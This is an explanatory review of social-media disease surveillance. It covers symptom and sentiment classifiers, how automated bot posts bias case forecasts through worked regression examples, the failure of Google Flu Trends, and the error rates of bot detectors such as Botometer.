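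A correctly labelled post may not describe a case of COVID-19. One of the article's two examples is by someone who had been coughing for over a month. The other describes a man in another village who had drunk too much, felt unwell and had a temperature of 38 °C.

Counting posts that contain symptom keywords is a much cruder substitute for sorting them with a classifier. Yousefinaghani, Dara and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of COVID-19 Waves Using Social Media and Google Search*, used an algorithm that flags unusual weeks. In US states with an early first wave, it flagged a rise in tweets about symptoms before each wave, by 1.8 weeks on average. Tweets about masks, distancing and other precautions gave about half as much warning.

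However, symptom tweets also rose sharply in March in states such as Alabama and Texas, where no first wave followed that spring. Yousefinaghani and colleagues read a sample and found that only 20% reported the writer's own symptoms. Most of the others expressed fear. In the states that had already had a first wave, symptom tweets gave advance warning of only about 3% of second waves.

Newer classifiers use language models to label posts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Weibo posts from Guangdong province in 2025 for *Real-Time Influenza Surveillance Using DeepSeek-Augmented BERT Classification on Chinese Social Media*. They gave the Chinese model DeepSeek a page of rules and had it label 2,500 posts. The rules excluded old illnesses, vaccine news and figures of speech such as "so handsome it gives me a fever". On 200 posts that two people had also labelled, DeepSeek's labels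 matched theirs 91.5% of the time. The researchers then used DeepSeek's labels to train a smaller model, which reached an F1 score of 0.80 on posts from later weeks.

This classifier had only a small advantage over keywords. Week-to-week changes in its index correlated at 0.52 with changes in official flu-like illness, compared with 0.48 for a keyword count that excluded news phrases. With 44 weeks of data, the 95% interval for the 0.52 correlation is 0.27 to 0.71. The index rose and peaked one week before the official figures, but the data cover only one season.

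Chen and colleagues also divided the number of illness posts by the total number of posts they collected that week, all of which matched flu keywords. A burst of news or automated posts about flu could therefore lower their index, whereas it would raise most other indexes.

### Are the people who post really ill?

All these studies compare totals, but Daughton (2020), working with Rumi Chunara and Michael Paul, followed individuals in *Comparison of Social Media, Syndromic Surveillance, and Microbiologic Acute Respiratory Infection Data*. Volunteers in a US project filled in weekly symptom surveys and shared their Twitter names. They also sent in nasal swabs for laboratory tests when they fell ill, but the published results compare tweets with the surveys, so they don't show whether tweets match confirmed infections.

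Of 396 volunteers, 81 had public tweets and had returned at least one survey with symptoms and one without. They wrote 51,141 tweets during the study. A keyword search followed by hand-checking found 26 that might describe a cold or flu. Only two of these came within a week of a survey that reported symptoms.

The researchers also tried using the themes of a person's tweets over the previous week to predict whether that person would report symptoms. Their model scored 0.51, almost the same as guessing (0.5). Predictions based on how often people tweeted, retweeted and mentioned others were barely better, at 0.53.

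In the study by Bodnar and colleagues, by contrast, about half of the flu patients mentioned their illness. Those patients had been to a doctor, whereas a runny nose was enough to count in Daughton's survey. The prediction model also had a difficult task because Daughton's volunteers wrote about 35 tweets a week, so a single complaint about a fever would almost disappear in the weekly average.

A count can still work when only a very small share of patients post, as long as there are enough patients. If 2% post, 10,000 patients produce about 200 illness posts, and chance typically moves the count by about 14, or 7%. In a town with 200 patients, the same rate produces four posts, and chance typically moves the count by two, or 50%. Daughton's results are therefore a stronger argument against local counts than against national ones. They also don't show whether the patients who post resemble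 those who don't.

People can also be sincerely wrong about which illness they have. *Twitter Influenza Surveillance* (Mowery, 2016) examined the 2011–2012 season, when laboratory-confirmed flu in the United States peaked about three months late. Tweets from people who said they had the flu still rose in late 2011, as they would in a normal year. Many of these people presumably had colds and assumed it was flu because it was December.

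Mowery used those months to estimate how many flu tweets are misdiagnoses. He took the level of flu tweets in midsummer as background and calculated how far each week in late 2011 exceeded it:

$$m_t = \frac{f_t - n_t}{n_t}$$

In this formula, $f_t$ is the share of tweets that report flu and $n_t$ is the background level. If the background is 20 tweets per million and a December week has 50, $m_t$ is 1.5. Mowery assumed that the excess fell steadily to zero by June and that the same pattern returned every year. If the background is 16 per million the next year, the same week should contain 1.5 × 16 = 24 misdiagnoses per million. Adding up all the weeks gave 47,907 misdiagnoses among 121,234 flu tweets, or about 40%.

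Mowery calls this a rough estimate. He based it on five months of one unusual season, and it may be too high, because subtracting the misdiagnoses made the next two flu seasons appear to start late. The correction raised the correlation with confirmed flu from 0.72 to 0.81 over the whole period, but only from 0.84 to 0.85 when he left out the season the estimate came from. When he estimated misdiagnoses from the other two seasons, the tweets still showed a normal winter in 2011–2012.

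A better classifier cannot correct for people who misdiagnose themselves, since "I have the flu" is an illness post whether or not the writer is right. How much these mistakes matter depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. Official figures for flu-like illness also include people with other infections, and infection tweets matched those figures fairly well in the same odd season (0.80 in the table above). COVID-19 case counts usually require a positive test, so every post from someone who mistakes a cold for COVID-19 adds an error.

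### How a program scores mood

Sentiment analysis gives each post a score, usually from −1 for very negative to +1 for very positive. The simplest programs use a lexicon, a list of words with a value for each. VADER, a popular program of this kind, has a lexicon of more than 7,500 entries, including slang and emoticons, and adjusts the total for negation and for words such as "very". It often misscores sarcastic posts. Medical language can also cause errors. For example, "I tested positive" can get too high a score if the lexicon lists "positive" as a cheerful word.

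Forecasters then either count the negative posts or average all the scores. If twice as many people complain about being ill and everyone else also posts twice as much, the count doubles but the average stays the same. If a bot adds 100 neutral case updates to 100 posts that average −0.4, the average rises to −0.2, which looks like an improvement in public mood.

Mood should follow cases if patients and their relatives write a large share of the posts and sound unhappy. Mood could also influence cases, since people who are angry about masks may be less likely to wear one. But people also get upset about lockdowns, elections and news from other places, and they can get used to high case numbers. It isn't obvious which of these effects will be strongest in a given month.

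### Forecasts from mood

In *Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 Cases and Deaths Using Twitter Sentiment*, Askay, Molony and colleagues (2022) used VADER to score the sentiment of about 2 million US tweets containing "covid" from January to March 2020. They averaged the scores for each state and day, and predicted each state's cases from the average sentiment, the date and the state's name.

They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in cases that a model accounts for. A linear regression reached 0.33 with the same day's sentiment and 0.38 with the previous day's. A more flexible method, k-nearest neighbours, reached 0.98 and 0.96 respectively. More negative tweets were associated with more cases.

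The tweets probably contributed little to the 0.98. K-nearest neighbours predicts by averaging the most similar training examples. Askay and colleagues divided their data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, but they describe no step to keep the days next to a predicted day out of the training data. The method could therefore predict New York's cases on 20 March by averaging its cases on 19 and 21 March, using only the date and the state. A real forecaster would not have the figure for 21 March. The researchers did not fit a model without sentiment, compare their results with a forecast from past cases, or test the model on later dates.

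The relationship between mood and cases does not hold over a longer period and more places. *Towards using Tweet sentiment for infectious disease detection* (Stassinos, Anderson and Züfle, 2025) started with 57 million US tweets about COVID-19 from February 2020 to March 2021 and kept those by individual people. It scored their mood with four programs and compared the average in each county with the county's cases.

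Three programs gave correlations between −0.02 and −0.06, and VADER gave +0.02. With so much data these correlations are statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for only 0.4% of the variation. Askay and colleagues had also used VADER when they found a relationship in the opposite direction.

The overall figures are weak because stronger relationships within the data cancel each other out. From March to early June 2020, counties with more cases had slightly more positive tweets. Stassinos and colleagues suggest that this was because people in many counties without cases were already gloomy about the virus. From mid-June to mid-August the relationship reversed, with a correlation of around −0.15. It turned positive again in November, and after early December there was no clear relationship. For individual counties over the whole period, the correlation ranged from −0.76 to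 0.51.

Stassinos and colleagues argue that sentiment could have served as an early warning where and when the correlation was strong. But a health department would have needed to know in advance whether gloomier tweets meant more cases or fewer. Poverty, age, education and other county characteristics explained at most 6% of the differences between counties. Some strong correlations are also likely to occur by chance among 1,442 counties with slowly changing curves. The researchers made no forecasts, so they reported no baseline, forecast error or test on later dates.

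Other studies have compared forecasts with and without mood, with more encouraging results. *COVID-19 case prediction using emotion trends via Twitter emoji analysis* used the emojis in tweets as a measure of emotion. Adding emojis made forecasts for Germany, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand worse in only 3 of 192 comparisons. In one German period, it reduced the error score for the shortest forecasts from 8.8 to 6.8. The comparisons overlap because each period appears with forecast windows of 7, 14, 21 and 28 days, so they provide less evidence than 192 independent comparisons would. *COVID-19 Outbreak Forecasting Based on Vaccine Rates and Tweets Classification* added both tweet sentiment and vaccination rates to past cases at once, so it is hard to tell how much the tweets contributed.

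Wu, Tanim and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning approach for enhancing pandemic prediction*, forecast cases in the 46 counties of South Carolina with a neural network that used past cases and deaths, population data and the sentiment of local tweets. They compared it with an ARIMA model and a forecast that repeats the latest figure. The network clearly beat the repeated figure, but adding the social media data brought only what they call a mild to moderate improvement. They picked the starting dates of their training and test data at random, so the network may have trained on weeks after the ones it had to predict.

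## How automated posts distort the count and the forecast

Whether a forecaster counts all posts, illness posts or negative posts, software can add to the total. How much this harms the forecast depends less on the number of automated posts than on whether that number changes. To see why, write the count as

$$x_t = h_t + b_t$$

where $h_t$ is the number of posts that people write on day $t$ and $b_t$ is the number of automated posts. The forecaster knows only the sum, $x_t$. She fits a straight line to past data and uses it to predict cases:

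$$\hat{y}_t = a + \beta x_t$$

This model leaves out past cases and the delay between posts and cases, which are introduced later. In the invented examples below, people write 1,000 posts on an average day and there is one case for every two of their posts, so an average day has 500 cases. Without automated posts, the fit would give $a = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

### A steady share of automated posts does no harm

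Suppose software adds one post for every four that people write, perhaps because bots repost whatever is popular. The count on an average day is then 1,250. A regression on these data gives a $\beta$ of 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the forecast is still 0.4 × 1,250 = 500. In general, if $b = kh$, the regression divides the weight by $1 + k$ and the forecast stays the same.

A fixed daily number of automated posts does not bias the forecast either. If a news bot posts 24 updates a day, the regression lowers $a$ by 12, which cancels them out.

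A forecast can therefore work even if bots write most of the posts, as long as their share stays the same as during training. If the bots in the example start adding one post for every two human posts, the count rises to 1,500 and the forecast to 600, which is 20% too high.

### Random automated posts weaken the signal

If the number of automated posts varies at random, with no connection to illness, a high count might mean many patients or just many automated posts. The regression therefore gives the count less weight.

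The formula for the slope of a fitted line is $\text{Cov}(x,y)/\text{Var}(x)$. Automated posts add nothing to the top of this fraction, because they are unrelated to cases, but they do add to the variance at the bottom. If $\gamma$ is the weight that human posts alone would get, the result is

$$\beta = \gamma \, \frac{\text{Var}(h)}{\text{Var}(h) + \text{Var}(b)}$$

If human and automated posts both vary with a standard deviation of 300, the fraction is one half and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. On a day when people write 1,600 posts, there are 800 cases, but the model predicts only 650.

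The lower weight is still the best choice for such a noisy count. It gives a typical error of about 106 cases, compared with 150 for ignoring posts and predicting 500 every day. Without the automated posts, the forecast in this artificial example would have no error.

Bots shrink $\beta$ further in a model that also uses past cases, as any useful forecast should. Past cases predict much of the variation in human posts, so only the remaining variation can improve the forecast. If past cases account for three-quarters of the variance in human posts, 22,500 of the original 90,000 remains. The fraction is then 22,500 / (22,500 + 90,000), or one fifth, and $\beta$ falls to 0.1. A forecaster might conclude that posts add almost nothing to case data, without realizing that bots made $\beta$ so small.

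### A flood after training becomes false cases

The simplest way for bots to distort a forecast is to send a sudden burst of posts, called a flood, after the forecaster has fitted the model. A flood of $b$ posts adds an error of $\beta b$ cases to the forecast. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a flood of 2,000 posts adds 1,000 false cases, raising the forecast for an average day from 500 to 1,500.

The flood can also distort later forecasts if the forecaster refits the model without removing it. Suppose she uses 30 days of data, human posts vary with a standard deviation of 300, and the flood falls on an otherwise average day. Regression uses squared deviations, so that one day adds more to the variance of the count than all the human variation does. The weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.21, and a real rise in patients' posts would then move the forecast less than half as much as it should.

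A flood of automated posts can raise the count even if the posts have nothing to do with the disease. According to *Using SNSs for early detection of disease outbreak in developing countries*, Nigerians in early 2020 often added coronavirus hashtags to unrelated tweets to reach more people. One such tweet promoted a relaxing lifestyle and wished readers a good start to the week. A company that scheduled hundreds of advertisements like this would raise the COVID-19 count without meaning to.

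### Deleting bots can look like the end of a wave

Platforms sometimes remove large numbers of automated accounts. This improves the data in the long run, but it can make a model trained before the removal forecast too few cases. In the example with one automated post for every four human posts, $\beta$ was 0.4. If the platform deletes all the bots overnight, the count falls from 1,250 to 1,000 and the forecast from 500 to 400. A health department could mistake this for a 20% fall in cases. Refitting the model would correct the forecast, but only after enough new data had come in.

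Deletions can also make old data misleading. A researcher who downloads last year's posts today may get an archive that lacks posts from bots the platform has since removed. A model trained on that archive would have a $\beta$ of 0.5. If it were used on a live count that still contains 250 automated posts, it would predict 625 cases instead of 500. Testing the model on other days from the same archive would not reveal the error, because the bots' posts would be missing from those days too.

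### How one burst can last two weeks

Many models use the counts from several previous days. Lamsal, Harwood and Read (2022), in *Twitter conversations predict the daily confirmed COVID-19 cases*, forecast Australian cases with tweet counts from the same day and each of the previous 14. Leaving out the same day and past cases, the part of such a model that uses posts looks like this:

$$\hat{y}_t = a + \sum_{l=1}^{14} \beta_l \, x_{t-l}$$

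A flood of $B$ posts adds $\beta_1 B$ cases to the next day's forecast, $\beta_2 B$ to the one after, and so on until day 14. If the 14 weights are equal and add up to 0.5, a flood of 2,000 posts adds about 71 false cases a day for two weeks. The error still totals 1,000 cases, but it is harder to spot because it looks like a modest rise in infections.

Fitted weights are rarely so even. Counts on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so a regression can't easily separate their effects and may give them large weights with opposite signs. Suppose the weights for the first three days are 0.9, −0.7 and 0.3, and the rest are zero. They also add up to 0.5, so the forecasts are sensible as long as the count changes slowly. But a one-day flood of 2,000 posts adds 1,800 cases to the first day's forecast, subtracts 1,400 from the second day's, which would make it negative, and adds 600 to the third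 day's.

The error can last even longer when the model forecasts several days at once, because it uses its forecast for each day as a past value when it predicts the next. If past cases have a weight of 0.8, 1,000 false cases on one day add 800 to the forecast for the next day and 640 to the forecast for the day after that.

### What changes with a logarithmic model

In the straight-line model, a flood adds the same number of false cases however many posts people write. A model that uses logarithms, such as the one by Skiera and colleagues for Germany, multiplies the forecast instead. If the weight on the logarithm of the count is $c$, a flood multiplies the forecast by

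$$\left(\frac{h+b}{h}\right)^{c}$$

In Skiera and colleagues' model, the weight $c$ was 1.724. The table shows how much 2,000 extra posts would change the forecast with this weight and two others.

| Human posts that day | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 1.724$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | × 3.3 | × 11 | × 62 |
| 1,000 | × 1.7 | × 3 | × 6.6 |
| 10,000 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 | × 1.4 |

When the weight is below 1, the logarithm dampens the effect of a flood of automated posts on the forecast. A weight as high as the German one greatly amplifies that effect, most of all in small places or early in an epidemic, when there are few human posts.

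A steady share of bots is harmless here too, because it only changes the constant $a$. But a fixed number of automated posts makes the count understate the growth in human posts. Suppose bots write 1,000 posts every day while human posts rise from 100 to 1,000. Human posts grow tenfold, but the total count less than doubles, from 1,100 to 2,000.

### Bots that repeat the case figures

Posts from bots that repeat the official figures contain no new information, yet a count of them can still pass a Granger test.

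Automated posts can predict official case counts because they repeat announcements that the national dataset doesn't yet include. Suppose each state announces its cases in the morning and the national dataset includes them the next day. A group of bots reposts the announcements, producing one post for every ten cases. Today's bot posts then predict tomorrow's national figure perfectly, though the forecaster could get the same figure more reliably from the announcements. A model fitted to this data forecasts ten cases per post. With no change in cases, its forecast would double if the bots' owner doubled the number of accounts, and fall to zero if the platform suspended them.

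The posts can also pass because the model they have to beat is too simple. Imagine that cases rise by 10% a day while a wave grows and fall by 10% a day while it shrinks. A model that uses only yesterday's cases can't tell which phase it is in. News bots could help, because they repost 200 headlines a day during the rise and none during the decline. At around 1,000 cases a day, this rule would get both phases right:

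forecast = 0.9 × yesterday's cases + number of headlines

The model predicts 1,100 cases in the rise and 900 in the decline. Two days of case counts would have given the same information. If journalists have lost interest by the next wave, the bots will have nothing to repost, and the model will predict a fall to 900 when cases are rising to 1,100. Including more past case counts in the comparison protects against this mistake, but not against the head start.

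People post in response to case reports. In the 12 European countries that Gencoglu and Gruber studied, Twitter activity rose sharply after 28–29 February 2020, around the time all of them had at least one confirmed case. Owuor and Hochmair (2023) found that news articles came before reported cases in 10 of the 12 countries they studied, so bots that only reposted those articles could also have seemed to predict cases.

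One result from Lamsal and colleagues could have a similar explanation. They sorted tweets into groups by vocabulary and mood and ran a Granger test on each group's daily count at 14 lags. Only five of the 54 counts passed at every lag. One was the count of positive tweets in a vocabulary group whose typical words included "case", "new_case", "record", "update" and the names of Australian states. These tweets sound like daily case bulletins. People write such posts too, and the researchers did not check which ones came from software. Passing the test does not show that the count would still help forecast cases if the number of bulletins changed.

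Tweets about scientific papers illustrate how easily automatic feeds multiply. Some funders and publishers treat the number of tweets about a paper as a sign of its impact. *Tweets as impact indicators* (Haustein, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) identified 47 accounts that automatically tweeted links to papers on the preprint server arXiv. These accounts had produced 9% of the 50,068 tweets about a set of papers from 2012, although most of the accounts were created after that year. A single mathematics professor ran 32 of them, one for each branch of mathematics, using a script that someone else had shared online.

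Haustein and colleagues thought that people had set up most of these feeds because it was easy, not to manipulate anything. Similar feeds for case figures would do little harm to a forecast as long as they kept posting at the same rate, but they would distort it if someone copied the script 32 times or turned it off.

### A flood with one mood

A flood of automated posts can affect a measure of mood very differently depending on what the posts say. Suppose people write 1,000 posts on an average day, 400 of them negative. Software then adds 2,000 posts that are either all alarmed ("hospitals are full, stay home") or all neutral ("today's case figures are out").

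| | No flood | Alarmed flood | Neutral flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Negative posts | 400 | 2,400 | 400 |
| Negative share | 40% | 80% | 13% |

A model that predicts 500 cases from 400 negative posts counts each negative post as 1.25 cases. A flood of 2,000 alarmed automated posts therefore adds 2,500 false cases, compared with 1,000 in the model that counts all posts. The error is larger because there are fewer negative posts than posts overall, so each one represents more cases. A flood of neutral posts doesn't affect the negative-post model.

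The neutral flood does affect a model based on the share of negative posts. If a share of 40% corresponds to 500 cases and the forecast is proportional to the share, the flood cuts the forecast to 167 cases, so harmless case updates could hide an outbreak.

### Is there evidence that floods ruin forecasts?

These examples show what a flood of automated posts would do, but not how often such floods happen or how large they are. Lamsal and colleagues write that methods based on post volume "get heavily affected by avalanches" of automated posts, and this is one of their main reasons for splitting the count by topic. They make the claim twice, without citing a source or testing it. They also don't describe any step for identifying bots, so they could not compare forecasts with and without automated posts.

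Bots that repeat the same text can't have contributed much to their own counts. Of the 305,418 Australian tweets they used, only 533 were exact copies of another tweet. In their worldwide collection of 21.3 million tweets, the share was about 0.6%. Bots that vary their wording would not show up as copies, but the collection includes only geotagged tweets, and an automated account has little reason to attach a location.

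Adding the total number of tweets improved the Australian forecasts, reducing the RMSE from 343 to 289 cases over two weeks in August and September 2021. This does not disprove the claim about avalanches of automated posts, since there may have been none in those weeks. The daily count averaged 493 tweets, so 2,000 automated posts would have made an average day's count about five times as large.

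A recent review makes a similar claim. Okebalama, Eke and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*, write that bots distort measures of public awareness and concern, "leading to flawed outbreak predictions". They give no forecast error and cite three other works for the passage:

- *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Kbaier, Kane and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on health misinformation.
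- *A Literature Review on Detecting, Verifying, and Mitigating Online Misinformation* (Bodaghi, Schmitt and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to detect and counter false information, along with datasets and fact-checking websites.
- *The social media Infodemic of health-related misinformation and technical solutions* (Rodrigues, Newell and colleagues, 2024) discusses how platforms' algorithms spread misinformation about COVID-19.

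None of the three is about disease forecasting. They are relevant to whether bots spread false claims, which is a separate question from how many false cases bots add to a forecast. Neither Okebalama and colleagues nor Lamsal and colleagues directly measure that error.

To measure this distortion, researchers could simply take a period with a known flood of automated posts, make forecasts from the count with and without those posts, and compare both with the cases that health authorities later reported. Culotta's *Lightweight methods to estimate influenza rates and alcohol sales volume from Twitter messages* (2013) came fairly close by simulating false outbreaks, but it used irrelevant messages in general, not posts from real bots.

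### Google Flu Trends failed without bots

The best-documented failure of a forecast based on online activity involved searches, and nobody needed bots to explain it. Paul and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with their baseline, which used only past official figures. Their table of average errors, in percentage points of doctor visits, includes these results for estimates of the current week:

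| Estimate based on | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past official figures | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Google's estimates alone were worse predictors than past figures in every season. In 2012–13 they greatly overestimated the peak, and adding them to the past figures increased the error by 50%. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues noted in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that Google had at one point predicted more than twice the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

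Google revised its model in August 2013, but its estimates, when used alone, had an even larger error the following season. This may be partly because of how Paul and colleagues tested them. They converted each season's Google figures into doctor visits using a weight fitted to the other two seasons. The weight for 2013–14 was fitted to figures from the old version, which had been too high, so the weight was probably too low for the new version. A forecast has the same problem if it uses an old weight after a platform deletes its bots.

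Lazer and colleagues accepted that heavy news coverage of flu might have contributed to the failure, but thought changes to Google's search service were a more likely cause. They also warned that the better monitoring people's online activity works, the more tempting it becomes to manipulate the data. Companies and political campaigns were already using tricks to make their products and candidates trend on Twitter. A case forecast that influenced lockdowns or share prices would create a similar motive, and at a weight of 0.5, two automated posts would be enough to add a false case.

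### How bots changed the picture of e-cigarettes

The evidence that bots harm research is better for studies that use tweets to examine opinions and habits. Allem and Ferrara (2016), in *The Importance of Debiasing Social Media Data to Better Understand E-Cigarette-Related Attitudes*, cite an estimate that 70 to 80% of tweets mentioning e-cigarettes came from automated accounts. They compare using these tweets to a tobacco survey in which 700 of 1,000 participants work for a tobacco company.

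*E-cigarette surveillance with social media data* (Allem, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) used machine learning to separate bots from people in about 6.2 million posts collected over four months, then compared the hashtags each group used. Bots were more likely than people to use hashtags about quitting smoking and about new products. Analysing all the posts together would therefore overestimate how often people on Twitter talked about e-cigarettes as a way to quit.

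Automated posts can greatly inflate the count. Suppose that 750 of 1,000 posts come from bots, and that 20% of the bots' posts but only 4% of people's posts mention quitting. Then 150 automated posts and 10 human posts mention quitting. Together they make up 16% of all posts, four times the rate in people's posts.

Even a steady share of bots distorts a study of public opinion, such as what people think about e-cigarettes. A forecaster can fit her count of posts to official case figures, and the regression corrects for any constant excess. An opinion researcher usually has no official figure to compare the tweets with, so she has to find the bots and remove them.

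## How much of the chatter is automated, and how well filters find it

Researchers look for unlabeled bots with detectors, programs that use an account's public activity to estimate how likely it is that software runs the account. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) reports that published estimates of the share of bots in health discussions range from 0.86% to 45%. Anyone who wants to remove automated posts from a count needs to know why these estimates differ and how often detectors are wrong.

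### How Botometer scores an account

The best-known detector is Botometer, which Indiana University launched in 2014. It downloads an account's profile and recent posts and calculates more than 1,000 features from them, including how often and when the account posts, the wording and mood of its posts, and the accounts it interacts with. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, compares these features with those of accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. It then gives the account a score from 0 to 1, which is higher the more the account resembles the labelled bots.

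Many of those labels are doubtful. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined the training data, which in 2019 contained 57,155 "bots" and 30,853 humans. The largest group of bots consisted of spam and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and the researchers who collected them had never claimed that the accounts were automated. Other accounts were labeled bots because they had joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow each other to gain followers.

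To estimate the share of bots from Botometer scores, researchers must choose a threshold above which an account counts as a bot. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, notes that there is no official threshold. Many researchers use 0.5, but some use 0.3 or 0.8. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored 521,991 followers of German political parties in May 2019, 67% counted as bots at a threshold of 0.5 and 51.8% at 0.76. Two other researchers had used 0.76 for the same parties' followers in 2017 and found only 9.9%. The share of bots is unlikely to have grown fivefold in 20 months, so the scores themselves had probably changed.

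Botometer also offers a second number, the complete automation probability (CAP), which is meant to be the actual probability that an account is a bot. To calculate such a probability, a detector has to assume how common bots are:

$$P(\text{bot}) = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + 1 - \pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the assumed share of bots among all accounts, and $L$ is how many times more common the account's features are among bots than among people. Suppose $L$ is 4. If half of all accounts are bots, as the ordinary score roughly assumes, the probability that this account is a bot is 80%. If 15% are bots, as the CAP assumes, the probability is 41%. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore classify the same account as a bot in the first case and as a human in the second.

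Botometer has to assume what share of accounts are bots, and researchers then use it to measure that share, which Gallwitz and Kreil call circular. They add that the assumed share, 15%, came from an earlier version of Botometer whose results nobody had checked by hand. This circularity can make an estimate look confirmed. *Assessing the Role of Social Bots During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, for example, used a threshold of 0.8, which put the share of bots at about 14%, and pointed out that earlier studies had found 9 to 15%.

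### Estimates for COVID-19

The estimates for COVID-19 differ in both their thresholds and the accounts they cover. Zong, Baheti and colleagues studied tweets about test results, deaths and supposed cures (*Extracting a Knowledge Base of COVID-19 Events from Social Media*, 2020). Gligorić, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at accounts with at least one widely shared post about the virus (*Experts and Authorities Receive Disproportionate Attention on Twitter During the COVID-19 Crisis*, 2020). *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* covered people discussing vaccines. Zhang, Song and colleagues covered a single week in January 2022 (*Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, 2023). Two further studies used other detectors, Bot-Hunter in *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities Using a Novel Twitter Dataset* (2020)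 and tweetbotornot in *The Mutual Influence of the World Health Organization (WHO) and Twitter Users*.

| Study | Detector and threshold | Accounts checked | Share flagged as bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Botometer CAP, 0.6 | 7,326 | 2.4% |
| Gligorić and colleagues | Botometer CAP, 0.25 | 5,000 | 3.3% |
| *Social Bots' Involvement* | Botometer score, 0.5 | 102,844 | 8.9% |
| *Characterizing COVID-19 Misinformation Communities* | Bot-Hunter, 0.75 | 3,629 | 14% |
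| *Assessing the Role of Social Bots* | Botometer score, 0.8 | about 285,000 | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Botometer score, 0.5 | 45,590 | 22% |
| *The Mutual Influence* | tweetbotornot, 0.5 | 656,805 | 67% |

The two lowest figures come from the CAP, which assumes that bots are fairly rare. The threshold can't explain the difference between 8.9% and 22%, because both of those studies used Botometer's ordinary score with a threshold of 0.5.

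Zhang and colleagues may have counted many news organisations as bots. The accounts they labelled as bots had 629,052 followers on average, compared with 3,788 for those labelled human, and often used the words "news" and "world" in their profiles. The researchers think that bots were posing as official media. A simpler explanation is that many of these accounts belonged to the media, since Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer also flagged the news agency Reuters.

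### Why the share of posts matters more

The percentages in the table are shares of accounts, but a forecaster who counts posts needs the share of posts. News reports can confuse the two. In the spring of 2020, a team at Carnegie Mellon University announced that about 45% of tweets about the coronavirus came from accounts that behaved like bots. WABE reported this as a share of accounts in its headline, *Researchers: Nearly Half Of Accounts Tweeting About Coronavirus Are Likely Bots*. The team had not yet published its study, and Bloomberg's *We Can't Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* (2020) objected that about a dozen news outlets had relied on a press release.

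If bots make up a share $q$ of accounts and each posts $r$ times as often as a person, their share of posts is

$$s = \frac{qr}{qr + 1 - q}$$

Gligorić and colleagues found that 3.3% of accounts were bots. At that share, bots would write 3.3% of posts if they posted as often as people, 25% if they posted ten times as often, and 63% if fifty times as often.

Automated accounts' share of tweets is often close to their share of accounts. In the vaccine discussions, 8.9% of accounts wrote 11% of tweets, and the 22% of accounts that Zhang and colleagues flagged wrote 26%. But Antenore, Camacho-Rodríguez and Panizzi (2021), in *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods*, found a large exception in tweets about Donald Trump and the virus from February 2020, where 18% of accounts were classified as bots and wrote 56% of the tweets. These accounts averaged about eight tweets each, and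 the others averaged 1.4. On the four other COVID-19 topics the researchers examined, the two shares differed by no more than three percentage points.

Very active accounts are not necessarily bots. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic on the Turkish Twittersphere* (2022), the most active 1% of accounts wrote a quarter of the 5 million tweets studied, but Botometer flagged only about 10% of these accounts as bots. If the flagged accounts were as active as the rest of that group, they wrote about 2.5% of all the tweets.

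A steady share of bots does not bias a forecast, so even an accurate average over several months is of limited use. A forecaster needs to know how the share changes from day to day, which she could estimate from daily samples. *Classification of Health-Related Social Media Posts* had more than 11 million tweets, too many to check within Botometer's usage limits, so the researchers drew 1,000 posts from each day and scored the accounts that posted them. If 20% of a day's posts are automated, a sample of that size will usually give a figure between 17.5% and 22.5%, assuming the detector makes no mistakes.

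### How often detectors are wrong

Davoudi, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks*, tested Botometer on Twitter users from a database of people who had announced a pregnancy. Two annotators read 10,417 accounts and labelled 413 as bots. On the accounts set aside for testing, Botometer found 54% of the bots, but only 28% of the accounts it flagged were bots (an F1 score of 0.361). It also wrongly flagged about 8% of the human users.

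Davoudi and colleagues then trained a new classifier that combined Botometer's score with other features, such as how often an account repeated itself or posted links, and whether its user name contained a person's name. This raised the F1 score to 0.700, and the classifier found 72% of the bots while wrongly flagging about 2% of the people.

Their definition of a bot included any account that did not seem to post personal information, even if a person ran it for a company or support group. This broad definition partly explains Botometer's low score, since Botometer is designed to find automation. The definition is useful for counting illness posts, because a maternity shop's post about flu doesn't mean that the poster is ill.

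A larger share of the accounts a detector flags are also false alarms when bots are rare. Antenore and colleagues tested Botometer on accounts that had discussed the 2018 US midterm elections, of which 37 were bots and 7,416 were human. It found about 90% of the bots but wrongly flagged 9% of the humans, or more than 600 people. As a result, only about 5% of the accounts it flagged were bots, and its F1 score was 0.10. On a different set of accounts, in which a quarter were bots, its F1 score was 0.79.

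In principle, researchers could correct for these errors. If a detector finds a share $d$ of the bots, wrongly flags a share $e$ of the people, and flags a share $f$ of all accounts, the true share of bots is

$$p = \frac{f - e}{d - e}$$

The formula is hard to apply because $d$ and $e$ change from one group of accounts to another. According to *The Mutual Influence*, tweetbotornot correctly identifies 92% of bots and 93% of humans. If those rates held for the paper's own accounts, the formula would put the share of bots at 71%, which is hard to believe. In a study of vaccine tweets from before the pandemic, Botometer flagged 3.9% of accounts. With the error rates from Davoudi and colleagues, the true share would be −9%, which is impossible.

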